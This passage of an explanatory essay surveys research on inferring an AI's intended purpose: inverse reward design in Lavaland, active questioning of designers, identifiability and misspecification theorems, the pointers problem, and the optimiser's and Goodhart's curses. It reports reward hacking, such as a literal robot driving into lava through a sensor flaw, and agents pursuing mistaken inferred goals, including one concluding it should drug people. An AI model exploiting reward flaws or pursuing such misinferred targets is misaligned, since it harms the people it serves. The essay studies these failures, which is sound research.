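Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in 2017 in Lavaland, a simulated grid world. Alice, a simulated designer, wants her robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Her training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. One robot maximises the reward that Alice wrote. The others use inverse reward design, each with one of the two approximations and the cautious planner. The researchers measured how often each robot entered lava.

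The simplest test was for side effects, the harm a robot does because its reward leaves something out. The robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, and the researchers drew the weights in the written reward at random. The robots that used inverse reward design avoided the lava, while the robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it.

Another test covered reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its reward. The robot had two sensors, and each reported whether a square was grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agreed in training, but in the test world one reported lava as target and the other reported it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally headed for the lava if the reward relied on the sensor that reported a target.

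A robot using inverse reward design can infer that a reward based on the other sensor would have produced the same routes in training. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. The lava square scores 1 if Alice meant one sensor and −0.2 if she meant the other, while a real target scores 1 either way. The cautious robot therefore prefers the real target. In the experiment, these robots entered the deceptive squares less often than the literal robot.

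These tests gave the robot clean indicators, which real robots rarely have. In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as 50 noisy numbers, whose averages depended on the terrain. Alice wanted to give targets +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, she collected 1,000 examples of those three terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the reward from the raw numbers. That formula gave lava an arbitrary score. The robots using inverse reward design still largely avoided lava, because some of the other formulas that would have worked equally well in training penalised it.

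In the other condition, Alice first built a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and then assigned her weights to the labels. All the robots did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target and the inference used only the classifier's output. A cleaning robot whose software sorts everything on the floor into "dust" and "furniture" would have the same problem with play sand, which it might label as dust.

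These results come from small simulated worlds, without human designers. The method also depends on having a candidate close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of three colours expresses what Alice wants, so the robot would have no correct candidate to find.

Caution also has a downside, because a robot that avoids everything it hasn't seen before will stay away from a giant pot of gold as well as from lava.

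### When the training world contains lava

Putting some lava in the training world might seem safer, because the robot could then learn about it. Suppose the training world contains the same 4-point shortcut and Alice could have written only two reward functions. A robot takes the shortcut if it is trained on the one that gives lava a weight of 0, and goes around if it is trained on the one that gives lava a weight of −10. The shortcut is worth 4 points more to Alice than going around if lava is harmless, and 6 points less if it is harmful.

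If *β* is 1, the formula gives these chances that she writes 0:

- if lava is harmless, e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.98
- if lava is harmful, e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + 1) ≈ 0.0025

Alice wrote 0, so the probability that lava is harmful falls from one half to about 1 in 400. The reward function is the same as before, but its effect on the robot is very different.

| How the robot scores the shortcut | No lava in training | Lava in training |
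|---|---|---|
| Literal reward | +4 | +4 |
| Average over the posterior | −1 | about +3.97 |
| Worst case in 100 samples from the posterior | −6 | +4 about 78% of the time, otherwise −6 |

The cautious planner no longer reliably protects the robot, because it considers only the candidates in its sample, and most samples of 100 don't include "lava is harmful".

The robot's conclusion is reasonable if Alice watched it cross the lava and was satisfied. But she may have looked only at the total score, or watched only runs that started on the other side of the map. In that case she forgot to include lava in the reward function, and the robot is wrong to infer that she approves of crossing it.

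A more realistic model of Alice would allow for forgetting. If the robot assumes a 20% chance that she ignores lava whatever its effects, the probability that lava is harmful is about 17%. The shortcut then has an average score of about +2.3, so a robot that chooses by average score still crosses the lava. It would go around only if it thought Alice was at least about 66% likely to forget.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their model of the designer is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes, such as forgetting a whole type of terrain. Because of this, adding more test homes for the cleaning robot can make matters worse if nobody inspects them carefully. If one home had a tray of play sand and nobody noticed the robot emptying it, the robot would conclude that its designers wanted the sand gone.

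### Asking the designer

An agent that tracks its uncertainty about the intended reward can ask the designer questions to reduce it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) replaces the single written reward with a series of such questions. For each question, the designer picks from a few reward functions the one that makes the agent behave best in the training environment. The agent updates its posterior over the intended reward after every answer.

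Their example is an agent that buys plane tickets for Alice. She likes low prices, but she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The best flight in training is a $7 nonstop. When she penalises only the price, the agent buys a $6 flight with a layover. After she adds a penalty for layovers, the agent buys the $7 flight, so she thinks she has finished. She never adds a penalty for overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picked one in training.

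With ordinary inverse reward design, the agent learns from this only that the $7 flight was the best. To find out about overnight flights, it has to learn how Alice ranks flights she wouldn't normally buy. It therefore offers her a choice between two reward functions that ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight, and the other a $6 overnight flight. She picks the first, and the agent learns that she will pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

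Comparisons like this can reveal much more than the designer's favourite. Naming the best of ten reward functions has ten possible outcomes, or about 3.3 bits of information, while ranking all ten has 3,628,800 possible outcomes, or about 21.8 bits.

The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew what Alice wanted. The subtraction stops the agent from asking questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice would be guessing.

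Mindermann and colleagues also designed a type of question for when whole reward functions are hard to compare. The agent fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest, perhaps by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

The researchers tested both types of question on simulated shopping among 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. Each agent learned in one training environment and then acted in 100 new ones. They measured its regret, which is how much less true reward it got than the best available behaviour would have given.

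Full inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from every possible reward function at once, did better on the first question. But after as few as five questions, agents that offered the designer fewer options had lower regret, even when they picked those options at random. Picking the options for their information gain reduced regret further, and the agent often recovered the true reward completely.

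In a harder test, the true reward depended on hundreds of interactions between features, although the questions were only about weighted sums of features. The agent still did well if its candidate rewards included such interactions. If it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, more answers left it with little uncertainty but high regret.

All the answers came from a simulated designer who made mistakes at exactly the rate the agent assumed. Real designers are unlikely to match the agent's model so well, and the researchers left tests with people for later work.

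Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that asking in this way doesn't help with lava that never appears in training. Alice answers by comparing how the agent behaves in the training world. If that world has no lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so her answer can't distinguish them. The researchers suggest that the agent could help design new training environments. If the agent put a lava shortcut in one of these and showed Alice both routes, she would be unlikely to overlook the lava.

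### Relaxing the assumptions

Several later methods replace one of the assumptions of inverse reward design with another. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) doesn't assume any formula for how people behave. It trains a network to predict the reward from behaviour, using examples for which the true reward is already known. The network can learn from clumsy behaviour, and in principle from gestures. But somebody has to supply the true rewards for the examples, and the people the network later serves have to behave like the people in those examples.

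*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a written reward, as inverse reward design does, but corrects it using people's judgements of the agent's behaviour. For example, a reward for average traffic speed can lead vehicles to block the on-ramps to a highway. The method trains an agent on the written reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference agent. The method then changes the reward only where the reward gave bad behaviour a high score. On benchmarks built to provoke reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a whole reward from people's preferences. The method needs a suitable reference agent and people who can recognise bad behaviour, but it doesn't need a theory of why the designer made her mistake.

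A more basic objection is that there may be no single true reward for the robot to find. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor has mixed up the switches. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. They conclude that the robot should infer which states she expects it to reach or avoid, and that their result rules out methods like inverse reward design.

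That conclusion seems too strong. In their example, the reward depends on which switch the robot presses, because it cannot act after it reaches an end state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attach rewards to states, so the supervisor could reward the safe state itself. She would then expect the robot to press the wrong switch, but it would press the right one. The example does show that the robot has to know both what the world is like and what its designer believed about it.

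Language models can also fill the gaps, because they are trained on a lot of human writing about lava and similar hazards. Most work that uses them this way starts from instructions or demonstrations rather than a written reward function. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learns from demonstrations paired with plain-language instructions. A language model takes both as input, clarifies ambiguous instructions and marks which features of the situation are relevant. Training then keeps the other features from affecting the learned reward.

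This lets the robot learn from fewer demonstrations, and its designers don't have to work out every relevant feature themselves. But the robot now depends on the language model to identify which features matter. If the model marks lava as irrelevant to "bring me the cup", training teaches the robot to ignore lava, much as Alice's omission did.

Language models also make assumptions about how people express their wishes, but nobody has written these assumptions down as a formula with an adjustable *β*. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, on incomplete instructions. When the speaker expected listeners to fill gaps from context, GPT did so in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. When the speaker meant her words literally, feedback showed the models that filling the gap was probably a mistake, but Claude still did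 so in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. People in a related experiment also varied, and some kept their usual interpretation but became less confident in it.

The models were good at guessing what an ordinary speaker probably meant, but they adjusted only partly, or not at all, to one who worked differently. This is a serious weakness in an agent that infers its purpose. Inverse reward design has the same weakness if *β* is wrong, although its designers can at least see the assumption and change it.

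Other work trains or prompts language models to identify when they should ask for clarification. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent reports scores for its own uncertainty at every step, along with its reasoning and next action. These scores replace a posterior, so the agent doesn't need a list of candidate rewards. Their usefulness depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty.

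*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) comes closer to active inverse reward design. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a language model to hold a conversation and rewards each clarifying question by how much it helps predict the correct final answer. The model can ask in words, so it could ask about lava even if no training example contained any. In training, though, a simulated user who fully knows the true intent answers the questions, and the reward depends on a known correct answer. The designers of the cleaning robot may never have decided what they want it to do with play sand, in which case there is no correct answer to train on.

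## Why the evidence cannot settle the purpose

Every method in the last section relies on an assumption about how people turn their wishes into rewards, answers or instructions. It would be safer if the robot could learn from the evidence both what its designer wants and how she tries to get it.

Evidence can settle the AI's intended purpose only if that purpose is identifiable, meaning that unlimited evidence of the kind available could single out one hypothesis about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone never singles out what she wants. They also argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

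### Wants and plans

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* represents what she wants. The planner *p* is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. The agent sees only the result, her policy *π* = *p*(*R*). To make the agent's task as easy as possible, they assume that it already knows *π* completely, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her.

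Suppose a designer always gives the cleaning robot a higher score for finishing sooner. At least three pairs fit this perfectly.

| What she wants | How she plans | What she rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | She does whatever serves her wants best | Speed |
| Slowness | She does whatever serves her wants worst | Speed |
| Nothing | She rewards speed out of habit, whatever she wants | Speed |

The habit in the last row would produce the same behaviour even if she wanted silence or a dirty house. So any reward function can fit what she does if it is paired with a suitable planner.

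Most people would prefer an explanation that isn't in the table: she wants a clean home soon and hasn't noticed that a fast robot skips the corners. The agent needs a reason to prefer this explanation too.

Choosing wrongly can leave the designer much worse off. Suppose a fast robot is worth 1 point to her if she wants speed and −1 if she wants slowness, and the values are reversed for a slow robot. A robot that always goes fast has a regret of 2 if she wants slowness, because it gets −1 where it could have had 1. A robot that tosses a coin averages 0, so its regret is 1 whichever she wants, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever an agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

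### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the designer's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The habit explanation is that program plus a few extra symbols, so it is close to the minimum. In the other two rows of the table, the designer wants either exactly what she does or exactly the opposite. These explanations are almost as short, because each adds only a one-line planner.

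The sensible explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour and also specify which parts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where irrelevant numbers bias people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's wants and biases has to include how strongly anchoring affects them, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

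They conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation is probably longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the habit explanation takes 10,020 bits and the sensible one takes 10,200. An agent that halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit will favour the habit explanation by 2¹⁸⁰ to 1.

Even if the conjecture is wrong and no explanation is shorter than the sensible one, reversing the signs of both the designer's goals and her planning gives another explanation that is almost as short. Under this explanation, she wants the opposite of everything she seems to want, but plans so badly that she always gets the opposite of what she wants. An agent that accepted it would try to make the home dirty.

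Inverse reward design has the same symmetry. Its formula multiplies the designer's true weights by her skill *β*, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probability of the reward function she wrote unchanged. The robot can infer that she likes clean floors only because its programmers specified that *β* is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider some possible ways around the result. Program length depends on the programming language, so a specially built language could reduce the sensible explanation to a single symbol, but whoever built it would already need to know that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the habit explanation runs about as fast as the behaviour does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out all three rows of the table. But an agent could still meet this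 requirement by using the habit explanation in some situations and "she wants exactly what she does" in the rest, which spreads the complexity between the two parts.

Examining the person's brain is more promising. In an example from an appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the program that produces it is different, so someone who could read the program could tell which she wants. They would first have to know that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really stands for Bob's behaviour, which is hard to establish in a brain, where nothing has a label.

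### What stays open when the planner is known

Even if the programmers correctly tell the robot exactly how its designer plans, some ambiguity remains. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much remains for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless. A reward function can add about 5 points whenever the robot enters the kitchen and take 5 away whenever it leaves, without changing which plans are best. Researchers call this potential shaping, and write it as

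*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here the robot takes action *a* in situation *s* and ends up in *s*′. Φ gives each situation a number, such as 5 for being in the kitchen, and *γ* is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The robot can't learn from observing the designer whether her reward function contains such a bonus, but it doesn't need to know.

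Other ambiguity is harmless only while the robot stays where it learned. Suppose that vacuuming a rug in the test home cleans it half the time and frays it half the time. One designer values a clean rug at 10 and a frayed one at −4, which averages 3. A second designer values either result at 3. They make the same choices in that home, so the robot can't tell them apart. In a home with older rugs that fray 90% of the time, the average falls to −2.6 for the first designer and stays at 3 for the second. The first now wants the rug left alone, while the second still wants the robot to vacuum it.

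Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any average value you choose, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that value there. The theorem applies when rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as they do for the rug. If most situations in the new environment are new, the learned reward there depends mainly on which reward functions the learning method favours.

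Different kinds of data leave different things open, even in the same home:

| Source of unlimited data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Choices by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices by someone whose mistakes follow a known formula | Potential shaping, and how a reward is divided among an action's possible results |
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with mistakes that follow a known formula | Only the rewards for events that cannot happen |
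| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, without mistakes | Often, how much better one stretch is than another |

A person who makes mistakes can give the robot more information about her preferences than one who doesn't. Under the usual formula with *β* = 1, a person who makes mistakes picks the better of two options 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. Over many repetitions, the robot can work out the size of the difference from how often she gets it wrong. A person who never errs picks the better option every time, so the robot learns only the order of her preferences. It might know that she prefers a spotless floor to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to a broken vase, without knowing whether a spotless floor is worth a 5% risk of breaking the vase.

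For a robot that stays in the same environment, most kinds of data are enough to find the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity further. But a person's mistakes provide extra information only if they follow the assumed formula very closely, and the paper points out that real people's mistakes probably don't.

### Wrong models of the designer

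People often act on biases that simple formulas leave out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an error-free model of human behaviour is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. The practical question is whether a nearly correct model of the designer leads to a nearly correct reward.

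*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives conditions under which a method with a wrong model still infers a reward function that makes the same behaviour best as the true one does. A method that assumes perfect choices has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. A method that assumes noisy choices still finds the best behaviour when the person's mistakes follow some other pattern, as long as she chooses the best actions most often in every situation. But none of the standard models has this guarantee if it uses the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what actions lead to.

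The discount factor matters because impatience can look like a lack of interest. Suppose a resident can have a quick sweep today, worth 5 to her, or a deep clean that takes three days and is worth 8. Her discount factor is 0.8, meaning each day of delay multiplies a reward's value to her by 0.8, so the deep clean is worth 8 × 0.8³ ≈ 4.1 and she picks the sweep. The robot assumes that her discount factor is 0.95, so it infers from her choice that the deep clean is worth less than 5 / 0.95³ ≈ 5.8. If the robot can later finish a deep clean in a day, it will still prefer a sweep worth 6, although she would much rather have the deep clean.

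Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested a similar mistake on simulated people. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes ordinary noisy choice infers that the distant reward can't be much better. When the robot knew which bias the person had, the bias sometimes made inference harder and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming ordinary noisy choice harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did.

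A robot can also be wrong about which options a person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that this mistake can be catastrophic. Inverse reward design is particularly vulnerable because it depends on what else the designer could have written. If her software had no way to refer to play sand, the robot may assume she chose not to mention it.

### How large the errors get

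In their 2022 result, Skalse and Abate counted any change in the best behaviour as a failure, however small, and they expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the errors, using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order. The paper concludes that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

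Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a discouraging theorem. In their example, adapted here to the robot, a person sets the suction anywhere from 0 (quiet) to 1 (strong). The robot sees her choose 0.9 once and infers that she likes strong suction. In fact she likes quiet, but she has an odd attraction to a tiny range of settings around 0.9. The robot's model of her is almost perfect, because the range is so narrow that she would rarely choose a setting in it, but the only choice the robot saw was in that range.

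Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions vary continuously, such a quirk exists for any model the robot might assume and any set of choices it might observe. They consider such a quirk unlikely in practice, because it would have to occur exactly where the observations are.

They then show when small errors stay small. The main condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that a person's choices respond smoothly to her reward and never reverse. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better will not lead her to choose vanilla. Under this condition,

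expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × average error in the model

where the error in the model is a standard measure of how far its predictions are from what the person does. The constant *c* measures how strongly her choices depend on her reward. If the model's error is 0.01 and *c* is 1, the squared error in the reward is at most 0.02. If her choices hardly depend on her reward and *c* is 0.001, the limit is 20, which may be no limit at all.

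The guarantee can also be weak when people plan far ahead. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the model by

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in the factor / ((1 − assumed factor)(1 − true factor))

With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this comes to 500. The actual error may be far smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

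Their experiments did find much smaller errors. In grid worlds, simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control had to choose between a goal and a nearer, less valuable stopping place. In the game Lunar Lander, ten real people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then moved the robot's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards that policy. The inferred reward steadily improved, and small errors in the model never made it disastrously wrong.

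These tests are encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number in each, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A designer's purpose involves many more unknowns. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem of identifiability. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases.

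They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, because a small difference can change the robot's behaviour more than a large one. Changing the weight on cleanliness from 0.01 to −0.01 reverses what the robot does, while changing it from 1 to 100 has no effect if nothing else matters.

Better models of people produced better rewards in every experiment Hong and colleagues ran, so designers have good reason to improve their models. But this work doesn't establish a general level of accuracy at which they can stop worrying.

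### Wishes in the designer's own terms

All of these theorems assume that the person and the robot share the same list of possible situations, and that only the value she places on each one is unknown. Real people and robots may describe the world differently. People value things as their own model of the world describes them, including things they never observe directly, and a robot's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth named this the pointers problem in 2020.

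Suppose a resident wants the robot to take special care of a rug because her mother wove it. The robot can predict how every fibre will respond to suction and still have no variable for who made the rug. If it damages the rug and replaces it with an exact replica, its model will be in the same state as before. But the resident has lost the rug her mother wove, and no reward function over the robot's variables can represent that loss.

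The strawberry example was about which link in a chain of causes the designers meant. Here the robot may have correctly identified the resident's wish as the intended link but still be unable to represent what she wishes for.

A more accurate model of the world can make a person's purpose harder to infer, because some wishes depend on false beliefs. Many people in the nineteenth century thought that bad air, or miasma, caused disease. A householder who wanted her home free of miasma might have opened the windows, drained the cellar and thrown out rotting food. A modern robot has no miasma in its model, so it could interpret her wish as removing smells, killing microbes or keeping the family healthy. In her experience these mostly went together. But a strong-smelling disinfectant kills microbes while adding a smell. She never had to choose between these goals, so her past behaviour doesn't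 show which she would have picked.

Designers' purposes can also fail to cover situations they never considered. Suppose a later version of the cleaning robot can carry things to the bin, and it works for a man who hoards newspapers. The designers wanted residents to find their belongings where they left them, but they never discussed whether that applies to four tonnes of newspapers blocking the stairs.

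The robot could ask the designers, but how it asks may partly determine their answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about a puzzle on rational choice after hearing an argument for one side. Similarly, the designers may tell the robot to remove the newspapers if it first asks about fire safety, but to leave them if it first asks about property.

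An inferred target can be a proxy even if the designers' purpose was incomplete. Neth's main argument against maximising proxies needs only some ordering of outcomes from better to worse, and the ordering can have gaps. The designers can be certain that a clean floor is better than a flooded one and still have no view about the newspapers. The inferred target is then a proxy for the preferences they do have, but the AI has made up the part about the newspapers.

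Neth also describes several kinds of proxy, and an inferred target can be any of them. A target that ignores play sand leaves out something that matters. One based on a wrong model of the designer may include everything she cares about but weight it wrongly. The robot that removes smells for the householder tracks something that only correlates with what she wanted. Neth considers whether an AI could avoid this problem by learning people's preferences, and replies that this "seems no easier than constructing a proxy".

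### Knowledge of people from human text

The best reply to this argument is that people infer one another's purposes every day. Nobody who watched the designer reward speed would seriously suggest that she wants slowness and is acting against her own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people can make such inferences. Their theorem rules out learning what someone wants from behaviour and simplicity alone, but an agent can also use assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

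Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that researchers could find a small set of such assumptions and build them in. Large language models have since provided another source of these assumptions. People constantly write about what others want, what they forgot and what they meant to do, and a model trained to predict this writing learns to make similar judgements.

Human text is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies to it. People might write "I want a clean home" purely out of habit, and a model can predict the sentence without determining whether they do. Designers introduce the assumption when they build an agent that treats ordinary human interpretations as roughly correct. Few people would object to this assumption, and though it is short, it lets the agent use a great deal of knowledge.

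Even a much weaker assumption can exclude the strange explanations. For example, PreDCA's scoring rule rules out the explanation that the woman tidying her room wants it untidy, because almost any random policy would serve that goal better than her tidying does.

But the same rule can lead the AI to treat a regular mistake as something she wants. Suppose she always puts the scissors in the wrong drawer. If only one in 2³⁰ of the random policies that leave the room equally tidy would also put the scissors there, then the goal that includes the scissors' location gains 30 bits over the goal of tidiness alone. If that goal takes 15 more bits to write down, the AI concludes, with odds of about 33,000 to 1, that she wants the scissors there. A person would ask whether she had forgotten where they go. A model trained on human text might well ask too, which is an advantage.

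The size of this advantage depends on the agent's starting assumptions, because evidence can't correct them where two explanations predict the same behaviour. Suppose an agent starts out a million times more confident that the designer wants speed than that she wants slowness but consistently acts against her own goal. However long it watches her, the odds stay at a million to one, which is good enough for most purposes. But if it starts out only three times more confident that she overlooked the corners than that she doesn't care about them, and both explanations predict everything she does, the odds stay at three to one.

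Asking her can help, since the two explanations probably predict different answers. But the agent then has to assume that she understands the question and her own wishes. That is often reasonable, but less so when she has never thought about the matter or has a bias she doesn't recognise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many biases only recently, and that people are poor at noticing their own.

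People also disagree about what counts as a sensible interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model trained on text from both groups can learn both kinds of explanation, but its designers still have to decide which one it should use. Language models can also rely too much on what people usually mean. When a speaker meant her words literally, they still inferred things she hadn't said.

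Knowledge from human text also helps with the pointers problem. A language model's training text includes writing about heirlooms, so the model has some way to represent why an exact copy of the rug isn't good enough. The text also includes writing about miasma, so the model can probably explain why the householder opened her windows. This knowledge helps less with the newspapers, because people who have thought hard about hoarding disagree about when to override someone who hoards.

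Such a model would probably infer that the designer who always rewards speed wants the home clean before the residents get back. It could also infer that dust in the corners would annoy her. But the best route for the robot depends on how much dust she would accept to save ten minutes, and she may never have decided that.

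## How pursuing the inferred purpose magnifies the errors

An agent built to pursue its purpose compares many plans and carries out the one that scores best on its inferred target. If the inference is imperfect, a plan can score best because it is good or because errors in the target inflate its score. The more plans the agent compares, the more inflated the best score can be. An agent that used the same inference only to rule out a few bad plans might do little harm.

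### The optimiser's curse

The top-scoring version of the cleaning robot's software probably owed part of its score to sensor error. In the same way, the winner of an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth, even if the bidders' estimates are right on average. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. The optimiser's curse is the same effect in an agent that estimates the value of its actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the point that such an agent tends to overestimate the value of the action it chooses, even when no single estimate is biased.

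The curse also biases the agent toward the actions it knows least about. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by $2. Another five lose $20 each, and its estimates of them are typically off by $100. On average, the best-looking bad action appears to be worth about $96. An agent that trusts its estimates picks a bad action about 90% of the time.

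Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the agent to start with a prior about how good actions tend to be, and to trust an estimate less the noisier it is. These ten actions are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $15. An estimate with an error of $100 should get a weight of 15² / (15² + 100²), or about 2%. The agent marks the $96 action down to about −$3, leaves the best of the good actions at about $12, and picks that one. This works only if the agent knows which estimates are noisy. If it believes all of them are accurate to within $2, it takes only about $2 off the $96 action and still picks it.

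The cleaning robot can easily make this mistake. Its estimates are least reliable in situations the designers never considered, such as a home with play sand, and it may not recognise that these situations are different.

### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and named the result Goodhart's Curse. The agent can seek out errors in the definition of its goal as well as errors in its estimates.

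An agent that treats its target as an estimate, and corrects that estimate as it learns, can still suffer from the curse. Arbital explains why by distinguishing *V*, what people truly value, from *T*, the formal rule that defines what the agent estimates, and *U*, the agent's current estimate of *T*. For the robot, *V* is the intended purpose, *U* is the inferred target, and *T* might be "the reward function that best explains what the designer wrote". Evidence brings *U* closer to *T*, but any gap between *T* and *V* remains because the designers settled *T* when they built the agent.

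For example, suppose *T* defines human values as whatever human brains most want. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's warnings about the housecat as evidence. Later it scans a brain and correctly concludes that, under this rule, it should feed people heroin.

This limits how much caution can help. The robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava because it was unsure whether lava was bad. That kind of caution works only where the agent is unsure about *T*, and it fades as the agent learns, even where *T* is wrong. If designers choose a rule that the agent can never become sure about, the agent either can't learn much from people's behaviour or becomes so cautious that it never acts.

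According to Arbital, the curse should grow worse as agents become more powerful, because they search more options and find smaller flaws. It also says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and describes a case, credited to Garrabrant, where the curse does little harm. If value and proxy are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, choosing the option with the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high value, and the size of the loss is easy to calculate.

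### Three errors at once

An agent that infers its purpose can go wrong through the record, the inference and the pursuit. Suppose the true values of its options are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each of these three sources adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent picks the option with the highest apparent value out of 1,000.

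Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for errors like these. With these averages it becomes

expected true value = apparent value × 1 / (1 + *v*)

where *v* is the sum of the error variances. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so each error adds 0.25. The apparent values have a standard deviation of √(1 + *v*), and the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The agent therefore expects 3.24 × √(1 + *v*) and gets 3.24 / √(1 + *v*).

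| Errors | What the agent expects | What it gets | What it gets from 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| One | 3.62 | 2.90 | 4.35 |
| Three, independent | 4.29 | 2.45 | 3.68 |
| Three, perfectly correlated | 5.84 | 1.80 | 2.70 |

With three independent errors and 1,000 options, the best option is worth 3.24 on average and the one the agent picks is worth 2.45, so the agent's regret is 0.79. Perfecting the inference while leaving the other two errors in place would raise the average value of the agent's pick only to 2.65.

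The last row applies when every step inherits the same mistake. For example, the record might leave out play sand, and the robot might infer from the omission that people don't care about the sand. It might then use the same record to predict that nobody will mind an empty sand tray. Unlike independent errors, these don't partly cancel, so their standard deviations add up to 1.5 and the variance is 2.25 instead of 0.75.

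In every row, the agent still gets more true value when it has more options. Errors of this kind waste effort, but searching harder doesn't lead to disaster. With three independent errors, the agent has to search about 65,000 options to do as well as an error-free agent does with 1,000. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it needs more than 200 million.

### Heavy-tailed errors
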